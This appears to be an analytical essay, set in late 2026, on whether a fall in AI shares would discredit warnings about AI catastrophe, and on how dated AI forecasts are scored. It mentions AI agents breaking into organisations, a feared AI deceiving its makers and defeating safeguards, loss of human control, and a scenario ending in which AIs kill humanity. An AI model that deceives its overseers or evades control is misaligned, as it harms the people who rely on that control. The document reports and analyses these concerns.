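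### Sincere and self-interested

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper competitors at a time when they are asking the public for money. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the calls for a slower pace "very suspicious", but she also believes the companies are worried about the risks.

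This position explains the evidence better than a plot or pure public spirit would, because it accounts for both the warnings in 2013 and the lobbying against Chinese models in 2026. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took a similar view of herself in an interview with Palisade and invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

Officials can't know Amodei's motives, so they should judge a proposed rule by who would have to obey it, who would check, and whether a small competitor could afford to comply. Von Thun fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel". He prefers legal duties like those in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them and report serious incidents. Someone who fully believed Coxon's warning could also agree with von Thun.

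### What a failed sale would prove

The marketing charge makes a bust look like evidence that AI isn't dangerous. If the companies talked about extinction to convince investors that AI would be enormously powerful, and the investors then lost their money, it seems natural to conclude that AI was neither powerful nor dangerous. McNamee already held both halves of this view in October, before shares fell. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. She says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that predictions of extinction aren't detailed enough for this. Her objection makes the conclusion more tempting, because people who want a test of the predictions and don't have one may use the share price instead.

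Even if the warnings are marketing, it doesn't follow that an AI investment bust would discredit them. A burglar-alarm salesman has a reason to exaggerate the number of burglaries in your street. If his company goes bankrupt, you can infer that too few people bought alarms at his price, but not how common burglaries are.

Discovering that a salesman has a bad motive also gives no one a reason to believe the opposite of what he said. Suppose an official thinks, from the technical arguments alone, that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. She hears Amodei's warnings and raises this to 8%. If she then learns that he would have said the same things whether or not he believed them, she should ignore his testimony and go back to 5%. To go lower, she would need a reason to think the technical arguments were wrong, and his motives don't provide one. A bust could provide one if it happened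 because AI had stopped improving, whether or not anyone had used the danger to sell shares.

An investment bust should make people more careful with claims that only the companies can check. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that AI could soon help to improve itself. Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. If OpenAI's promises to investors turned out to be badly wrong, outsiders would have good reason to trust its private results less, but not to doubt the attack on Hugging Face, which outside investigators examined.

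A bust would also test the marketing charge better than September did. Once stories about powerful AI stop attracting investment, companies have little to gain by telling them. If executives then went quiet about extinction while Hinton and Bengio carried on, Burry would look right about the executives. If the executives kept warning people after it stopped helping them raise money, his explanation would be much harder to believe.

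## What happened to the warnings when AI shares fell in November 2026

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 was a partial test of the argument that a bust would discredit the warnings. If the argument is right, a steep fall should have four effects:

- Politicians say the fall proves the warnings wrong.
- Bills on AI safety lose sponsors.
- The public worries less about AI.
- The press loses interest in the warnings.

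By early December none of these had clearly happened. But the shares had recovered part of their losses, so the fall was only a mild test of whether a bust would discredit the warnings.

### From the October record to early December

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October, and so did Nvidia's shares. The main events after that were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
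| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls more than 5% |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading and rise 17% |
| 20 November | The S&P 500 falls 3.7%, Anthropic more than 8% and Nvidia 14% |
| 23 November | Nvidia brings back its chief executive, and its shares rise 31% |
| 1 December | The S&P 500 rises for a third day in a row |
| 2 December | Nvidia falls more than 3% |

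By the close on 20 November, the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record and Nvidia was 48% below its peak for the year, according to Fakti.bg, which relayed a Wall Street Journal analysis.

The Nasdaq almost certainly lost 10% that week, as NHPR reported, rather than the 5.3% reported by Fakti.bg. NHPR called it the worst week since March 2020, and a 5.3% loss couldn't have been the worst because the Nasdaq lost about 10% in one week in April 2025. The 5.3% figure is probably for Friday alone, when the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index, lost 5.6%, according to NDTV Profit.

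Shares in companies that supply data centres fell most. Those of the memory-chip maker Micron nearly quadrupled in three months, then lost more than half their value. Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows money to build data centres and rents them out, more than quadrupled after its listing, then lost the entire gain. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thought that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had burst, but that nobody could yet tell whether a larger AI bubble was bursting too.

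The rebound began on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned earlier that month. Daily Sabah reported that the company gained more than $950 billion in value that day and the Nasdaq 100 rose nearly 7%. But a share that falls 48% and then rises 31% is still about 32% below its peak.

The recovery was uneven. The Nasdaq came under heavy pressure again on 25 November, according to the Greek column *Γιατί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη δεν είναι φούσκα* (sofokleous10.gr, 2026). Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offering price of $83 that week, then reached $110.76 on 1 December, when Nvidia was still about 34% below its record, according to *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026). By then the S&P 500 was within 5.3% of its record, according to *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* (Head Topics).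 All three main American indexes still ended November lower, according to *Wall Street* (newsit.gr, 2026).

The November fall had not become a bust by 2 December, when the S&P 500 was up 8.1% for the year and the Nasdaq 6.2%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). Companies were also still spending. Hut 8, for example, had just signed a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of advanced AI models.

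In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest technology companies to cut its capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Kommersant's *Долги растут не по уму* (in Russian).

### What investors blamed

Reports of the fall mostly gave four causes:

- **Interest rates.** In September the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raised rates for the first time in over three years. This made it more expensive to borrow money for data centres.
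- **The midterms.** Democrats had promised tougher rules for AI companies and slower construction of data centres.
- **Nvidia.** Huang resigned after revelations of an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. He has said he doesn't believe she was a spy. On 20 November Reuters reported that regulators were also investigating the company's accounting. Investors already worried that Nvidia was lending money to its own customers, who used it to buy Nvidia's chips.
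- **Doubts about returns.** Technology companies could spend up to $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, while the higher forecasts of revenue from it reach only $3.6 trillion, according to an Axios estimate that Fakti.bg relayed.

None of these causes shows that AI had stopped improving, though doubts about returns could partly reflect doubts about what AI can do. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on some tests almost twice as fast as a year before. More computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Anthropic's AI had become better at helping the company improve its models.

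The rebound also had little to do with AI's abilities. Nvidia recovered about a third of its loss in one day because its board brought Huang back to run the company. Anyone who had lowered their estimate of AI's dangers when Nvidia fell would have had to raise it again when he returned, which would be absurd.

### What politicians said

On Sunday 22 November, two days after the steepest falls, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had claimed that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang expected later models to automate AI research and improve themselves, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He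 wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path".

Representative Yassamin Ansari replied the same day that regulation "can't wait until 2027" and that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called for the same two measures, plus a national moratorium on data centres. The Blaze had blamed the losses of 5 November on Ansari's earlier call for a pause, but she repeated the call after much larger losses.

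These replies show that the strongest supporters of a ban kept speaking out after share prices fell. They are weak evidence about anyone else, because Ansari and Sanders had taken their positions before November and would probably be the last to give them up. The response of a senator who was undecided in October would be better evidence.

President Trump doesn't seem to have used the fall as an argument against the warnings, although he had already said that AI wouldn't kill people. He pressed Nvidia to reinstate Huang, and told CNBC that the market's reaction to the resignation had "probably" been part of his reason. A president who responds to falling AI shares by trying to raise them is a problem for people who want strict regulation, whether or not he thinks the warnings are hype.

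No official seems to have argued publicly that the fall had refuted the warnings. Members of Congress were focused on Nvidia. On 1 December they questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for 12 hours about whether he had endangered national security, and were not convinced by his answers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). He was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. California's attorney general wanted to know what Nvidia had told investors about its ties to China.

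After earlier busts, Congress also targeted whatever it blamed for the losses. In November 2026 it blamed one company's conduct, and an inquiry into Huang's relationships and Nvidia's accounts will do little to control dangerous models.

### What columnists said

The closest thing to the predicted reaction appeared on 23 October, before the crash. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026) warned of a financial bubble and claimed that the industry had talked about extinction to make AI seem inevitable and to escape blame for its harms. He also thought large language models might be a dead end. The fall in AI shares supported what he said about the finances but neither strengthened nor weakened his other claims.

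A week earlier, Messer had written in *The death of humanity* (2026) that the end of humanity wasn't coming and that everyone predicting it was selling something. He also thought AI would bring the most magical age in history. A bust would embarrass people like him at least as much as people who warn of catastrophe.

Critics in November had other reasons for rejecting the warnings. An essay in Breakthrough Journal objected that every high-profile incident had involved models being tested in conditions meant to find their limits. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In reply to Wang's post, the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming at all and said the real danger was "technofascists". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, mostly agreed with Wang but complained that he had not promised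 Meta would slow down.

Several people who wrote about the crash distinguished it from the technology. The Greek column on sofokleous10.gr made the common comparison with the internet, which outlived the crash of 2000. Jared Bernstein, in *AI Bubble Update*, thought the bubble was deflating. He listed the possibility that AI could "go rogue and wipe us out" among the worries about the technology, and treated the financing as a much older kind of problem.

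This is mildly encouraging for the safety community because columnists help people decide what an event means. However, Leicht worried mainly about busy officials and voters.

### What happened to the bills

Several AI bills were already before Congress when shares fell. They included:

- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government had safety rules in place, and create a new cabinet-level agency.
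- A proposal from the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim for a safety board in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models before release.
- A proposal from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, to class AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue more easily.

*大型科技公司不应单方面决定公众将承担哪些人工智能风险* (2026), a Business Times commentary published after the election, describes the last two and notes that Trump had threatened to veto any AI bill he disagreed with.

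No sponsor seems to have publicly abandoned any of these bills by early December. This is very weak evidence that support has held, because a senator who has lost interest in a bill can usually just stop working on it. Bills that haven't passed will expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce them and ask colleagues to sign on again, so a loss of support would be easier to see in the spring.

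The election also makes a comparison difficult, because a safety bill could gain supporters in January just from there being more Democrats. One of them will be Abdul El-Sayed. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that he campaigned for an agency that would evaluate the most advanced models before release, much as regulators evaluate medicines. To detect an effect of the fall in share prices, we would have to look at members who served in both Congresses, particularly Republicans such as Hawley.

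### What the polls can show

Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in the weeks before the market peaked, so there is a good baseline:

- 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
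- 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported from an AP-NORC poll. Eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.
- 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
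- Most voters thought that Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. He published the comparison on 16 November, but the latest survey ended on 13 October, before the shares fell, so the comparison can't show how people reacted to the fall.

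A four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,705 adults, which ended on 9 November, began just after the Nasdaq's 5% fall. It found that 52% wanted the new Congress to focus on regulating AI and 19% didn't, according to Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump*. This suggests that the fall didn't end demand for regulation, but the worst losses came later.

After those losses, Americans were about twice as likely to call Huang's reinstatement a bad idea as a good one in an Economist/YouGov poll of 27–30 November, according to YouGov's *Democrats in Congress become less unpopular, Nvidia reinstatement is panned, and more* (2026). That question was about a chief executive, and nobody seems to have repeated the autumn's questions about AI's dangers since the crash, so we don't yet know whether concern about them has fallen.

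The most useful poll would repeat Quinnipiac's question about human survival. If each poll covered about 1,400 people, as Quinnipiac's did in March, the margin of error on the change would be three or four percentage points. A drop from 73% to 65% would clearly exceed that margin, but a drop to 71% would not.

Concern may hold up for two reasons. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% already had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a scandal at Nvidia would be unlikely to shock most of them. Also, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, against 33% for AI agents acting on their own, and a fall in AI shares doesn't make criminals less likely to use AI.

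The priority people give to AI is probably more fragile. Nine in ten respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted Congress to focus on the cost of living in its first 100 days, according to The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*. A bust that put people out of work could push AI further down their list of priorities.

### Did the press lose interest?

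The warnings grew more urgent while shares were falling. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Paul Christiano told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. People in London held a March Against AI Extinction on 21 November, the day after the market's steepest falls.

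Journalists kept reporting the warnings. Channel 4 News discussed the possible bubble and Hinton's fears in the same article and took both seriously. On 24 November Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some models too risky to release. The OhmyNews column *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* (2026) repeated the story in South Korea the next day. One anonymous researcher feared that models much smarter than people could deceive their makers, which would make many existing safeguards useless.

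These examples show that the press hadn't dropped the subject, but only a count of articles could show whether coverage had fallen since September. Alpöge's claim and Wang's post also gave journalists something new to write about. November was nothing like the long slump Leicht and Todd feared, in which AI would no longer seem urgent.

Some of the coverage was sceptical. The column in The Business Times said the people giving the warnings could be spectacularly wrong, exaggerating to win attention or funding, or right. It came out the day after Nvidia's rebound and didn't use the crash to decide which was true.

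### When warnings push prices down

The discrediting argument depends on share prices affecting how people see the warnings, but warnings can also affect share prices. CBS News reported that technology shares slipped on 14 September, after the heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. It was the first trading day after Amodei published his essay. A company that slows down may need fewer chips and earn less, so investors had an ordinary reason to sell. The scare passed quickly, and the S&P 500 reached its record three weeks later.

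Something similar may have contributed to the much larger fall in November. Investors expected the new Congress to restrict AI, and the Greek column gave fear of stricter oversight as one reason for the renewed selling on 25 November. Voters' worries about AI had helped to elect that Congress. To that extent, AI shares fell because people took the dangers seriously, and it would be perverse to treat the fall as proof that the dangers weren't real. But many of those voters were angry about data centres and electricity bills, so warnings of extinction were only partly responsible.

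News of AI advances can also frighten investors. On 1 December Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical way to solve mathematical problems that protect encrypted data, though nobody could yet use it for a practical attack. Head Topics reported that Anthropic's shares fell more than 4% before ending the day 4% higher. A trader who saw only the early drop could have mistaken it for disappointment with AI, even though the news was of an alarming new ability.

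### Why the test is weak

Less than two weeks passed between the worst of the losses and 2 December, whereas Todd was worried about the years after a crash.

Most people also hadn't lost much. Someone whose pension tracked the S&P 500 was still ahead for the year, and American employers were still adding jobs. People have little reason to look for someone to blame until a fall in share prices hurts them.

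What people conclude from a fall in AI shares also depends on its cause. The November fall followed a scandal about an affair and a suspected spy, which people can hardly take as proof that AI was never powerful. They would draw that conclusion much more easily if shares collapsed after several disappointing models, which did not happen in November.

Finally, the crash's effect on public opinion is hard to separate from the effects of other events. AI agents had broken into several organisations, including Australian government agencies, and candidates who criticised AI companies had just done well in the midterms. If the crash made 5% of Americans stop worrying about AI and the hacks made another 5% start, a poll would show no change.

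A made-up calculation shows how little a quiet November should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives the discrediting argument a 50% chance of being right. They think there was an 80% chance of seeing no backlash by early December if it is right, because the fall was short, and a 95% chance if it is wrong. Their confidence in the argument should then fall to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

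## How predictions with dates are judged

A missed date seems to prove a warning wrong, which a fall in share prices can't do. If people remember a forecaster as having said that AI would transform the world in 2027, and the world is much the same in 2028, they will think the forecaster was wrong, even if the forecast gave only a 30% chance.

### How a probability becomes a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in dated chapters. A fictional American company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In one of the two endings, AIs kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for more solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (in Romanian). Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

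*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but didn't claim to know that it would arrive then. By AGI, its authors mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

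The most likely year usually comes before the median because AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| Year AGI arrives | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 30% |

Her most likely year for AGI is 2027, but she gives only a 30% chance that it arrives by the end of that year. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is her median. A headline saying she predicts AGI by 2027 would misrepresent her view, because she thinks it probably won't arrive by then.

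Her median will also move later even if she learns nothing else about AI. If 2027 ends without AGI, she crosses out the first two columns, which leaves 70%. Half of that is 35%, and the total from 2028 onwards doesn't reach 35% until 2031. Her median is now two years later than it was two years ago, and anyone who remembers only the date will think she keeps postponing her forecast.

Detailed scenarios also tend to predict events too early because choosing the likeliest outcome at each stage can leave out probable delays. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time. Imagine a scenario with four stages, each of which has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. If the author always picks the likelier outcome, the scenario will span two years. But there is only a 13% chance that all four stages go quickly, and a 52% chance that they take four years or more in total.

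Kokotajlo and his co-authors are partly to blame for the confusion. His median had already moved to 2028 when they published. They considered moving the story back a year, but this would have taken a lot of time and they didn't think it would change the implications. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the scenario itself explained this only in a footnote until November 2025, when they added a note to the introduction. In July 2026 the same group published a proposal called *AI 2040*. Here the year is the date until which they want to delay superintelligence, but readers can't tell that from the title.

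### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Both had come a long way before they wrote *AI 2027*, and they kept moving afterwards:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

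In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom, and the Irish Examiner reprinted the article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Antena 3, relaying the same article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which would have looked like a seven-year delay to a reader who remembered 2027.

The AI Futures Project replied that the Guardian and others had compared the old most likely year with a new median. It said they had also mistaken the default output on its website, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years in nine months, which is still a large change. The project admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

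Three months later the forecasters reversed direction, after progress in programming had been faster than they expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's median dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. In August they moved the dates slightly earlier again and said they felt somewhat more confident.

On 5 November, METR published its report on faster progress at Anthropic. It estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic's progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. On that measure,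 reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

All of them now expect AI researchers to become so good in 2027 that a company would choose them over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

This revision depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the scores could exaggerate real improvement because they measure tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic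 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters have a standard way to judge probabilities, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The Brier score is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always answers 50% will score 0.25.

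Suppose Ann says there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and Bob says 95%.

| | Ann (30%) | Bob (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't arrive | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.95² ≈ 0.90 |
| AGI arrives | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.05² ≈ 0.003 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, Ann has done reasonably well and Bob has done terribly, although a newspaper could report that both had warned about 2027.

The missed date is also much stronger evidence against Bob's general judgement than against Ann's. Carol, a sceptic, gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by that date. Someone who initially thought Ann's and Carol's views of AI were equally likely to be right should now give Carol's a 58% chance, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%. The same calculation for Bob and Carol gives Carol's view a 95% chance. It would take a longer record to discredit Ann. If she gave 30% to ten unrelated events and none of them happened, something would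 probably be wrong with her method, because a good forecaster would have that much bad luck less than 3% of the time.

Forecasters can also be badly wrong by being too cautious. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now think had happened by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, slightly worse than Bob's.

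Many of the best-known predictions, such as Anthropic's statement about Nobel-level AI by early 2027, can't be scored because they come without a probability. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to make that prediction precise and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making predictions at all but should have made them more precise.

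### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Dario Amodei made his most quoted failed prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York in March 2025. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

The six months in Amodei's prediction ended in September 2025. Nobody has shown that AI was writing 90% of the world's code by then, and Greenblatt later put the figure closer to 50%. If Amodei meant code in general, he was wrong.

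Amodei was less wrong about his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a lower figure, reporting in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic, and they may count different things. Even by the lower figure, Amodei foresaw a huge change and got the date wrong by about a year, though only at one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

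The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, more systematically. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, so 100% means that events are exactly on schedule. It gives an overall figure of about 65%.

- The authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
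- They predicted that the leading company's annual revenue would hit $18 billion. OpenAI's reached about $20 billion.
- They imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises it to 75% using the mean or 84% using the median. The authors' 2025 graph of the time horizon for programming contained an error, so they graded themselves against both versions. Progress was slightly ahead of schedule on one version and a third behind on the other.

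Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research lowered the grade. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low figure mostly reflected a change of mind about how much AI had been helping at the start, and that progress since then had been less disappointing than the score suggested.

By August the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It also admitted that the chapter for mid-2026 was largely wrong. For instance, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The group has an obvious interest in a favorable assessment, but it published its calculations and conceded many mistakes.

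### Predictions that fell behind

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large panels of forecasters, asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84. The institute said in 2026 that, judging by recent test results, the median expert on its current panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

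Lifland made a similar mistake. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two well-known tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He had suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates, and had corrected for it.

Greenblatt was right to doubt the claim about code but too cautious about 2026. He had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* why he had come to expect much stronger results on large programming tasks whose answers are easy to check.

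Forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another in the same year. In a survey about 2025, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88%, but it was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn about half as much revenue as they did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting on the tests is little reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far away if they believe the tests measure the wrong things.

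The median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, has also moved both ways. In 2020 the first general AI system was expected in about 50 years. By December 2024 the median was 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's review of expert forecasts, and in July 2026 it was slightly later, at October 2032. METR's report came out too late to affect the July forecast.

### A column against regulation

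Jared Whitley, who has worked in the Senate and the White House, used missed dates to argue against AI rules in a November 2026 Townhall column. He cited Amodei's record as a reason to distrust the warnings and wrote, with Democrats about to take over Congress, that Washington shouldn't let itself be "gaslit" into regulating AI into oblivion.

- **Superintelligence.** Whitley says Amodei predicted in 2024 that it could plausibly arrive as early as 2025, then added three years at Davos in 2026. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, Amodei actually wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. At Davos he said that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months, as Observer reported, which hardly sounds like a retreat.
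- **Code.** Whitley is right that Amodei predicted 90% within months, and he cites Greenblatt's estimate of 50%. He leaves out everything that happened in 2026.
- **Runaway AI.** Whitley says that AI doesn't appear to be spreading itself across the internet. But Amodei was warning in September about the next 6 to 12 months, so his time wasn't up. AI agents had also already broken into real companies, though nobody had lost control of a swarm like the one he feared.
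- **Ethics.** Whitley claims that companies put no ethical constraints of any kind into AI. They do train models to follow written rules, although nobody can be sure how well the training works.

One of the four complaints is therefore largely fair. Even if all four were fair, Whitley would have shown only that Amodei predicts things too early, and a senator could sensibly add a year or two to Amodei's next predicted date. To conclude that "AI isn't going to kill us", Whitley would need an argument about whether people can control very capable AI, and he doesn't give one.

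### Who pays for being wrong

Predicting something too early probably hurts a forecaster's reputation more than predicting it too late. An early forecast fails on a date known in advance, when journalists may have little else to report. If AI does something remarkable sooner than forecast, they write about the AI instead of the mistaken forecast. Early forecasts also tend to come from a named person, such as Kokotajlo, while late ones may be the median of a panel's forecasts.

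News outlets treated the two kinds of revision differently in 2026. In January they presented Kokotajlo's later dates as a retreat. In November the military news site Defense One published an article (Croxton, 2026) under a headline that began *‘I was seriously wrong’* and continued that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Here the admission of error made the danger sound more urgent. But these are only a few headlines, and no experiment seems to compare the two kinds of mistake directly. Officials who had relied on a forecast that put the danger too late might also be far angrier if a disaster caught them unprepared, much as weather forecasters lose trust when they miss tornadoes.

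There is better evidence on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People trusted a number slightly less when they learned it was uncertain, mostly when the uncertainty was described in words. A numerical range had little effect on trust. The numbers concerned matters such as unemployment and migration, so readers might react differently to a range of dates for human extinction. Still, Kokotajlo could probably have given "2027 to 2040" without losing the trust of many readers who would have believed "2027".

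In *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015), Hohle and Teigen found that when people learn that an expert has raised or lowered a probability, they expect the next change to be in the same direction. A reader who saw the dates slip in January 2026 may therefore have expected them to keep slipping, but they then moved earlier three times in a row.

That expectation is sometimes reasonable. If a forecaster can predict the direction of her next revision, apart from the delay that each uneventful year adds, she should make that revision now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that she is responding to the evidence too slowly. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. He was probably too slow to take rapid progress seriously, even if critics thought him alarmist.

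The team has given people some reasons to trust it. It published its calculations, graded its own forecasts and paid a $500 bounty to a critic who found mistakes in its first model. But it told readers in August that it was more confident, then moved its dates sharply within three months. An official could reasonably conclude that the team is honest and that its forecasts need wider margins of error than it gives them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many sceptics didn't follow the team, though the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

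The November forecast may be hard to score. Since August the authors have given their probabilities on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow AI down, as the authors want, that assumption fails. Critics will then say that another date has passed without disaster, and the authors will say that their forecast no longer applied. To judge the forecast, someone would first have to estimate how much the slowdown delayed AI.

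## Whether the case for concern needs short timelines

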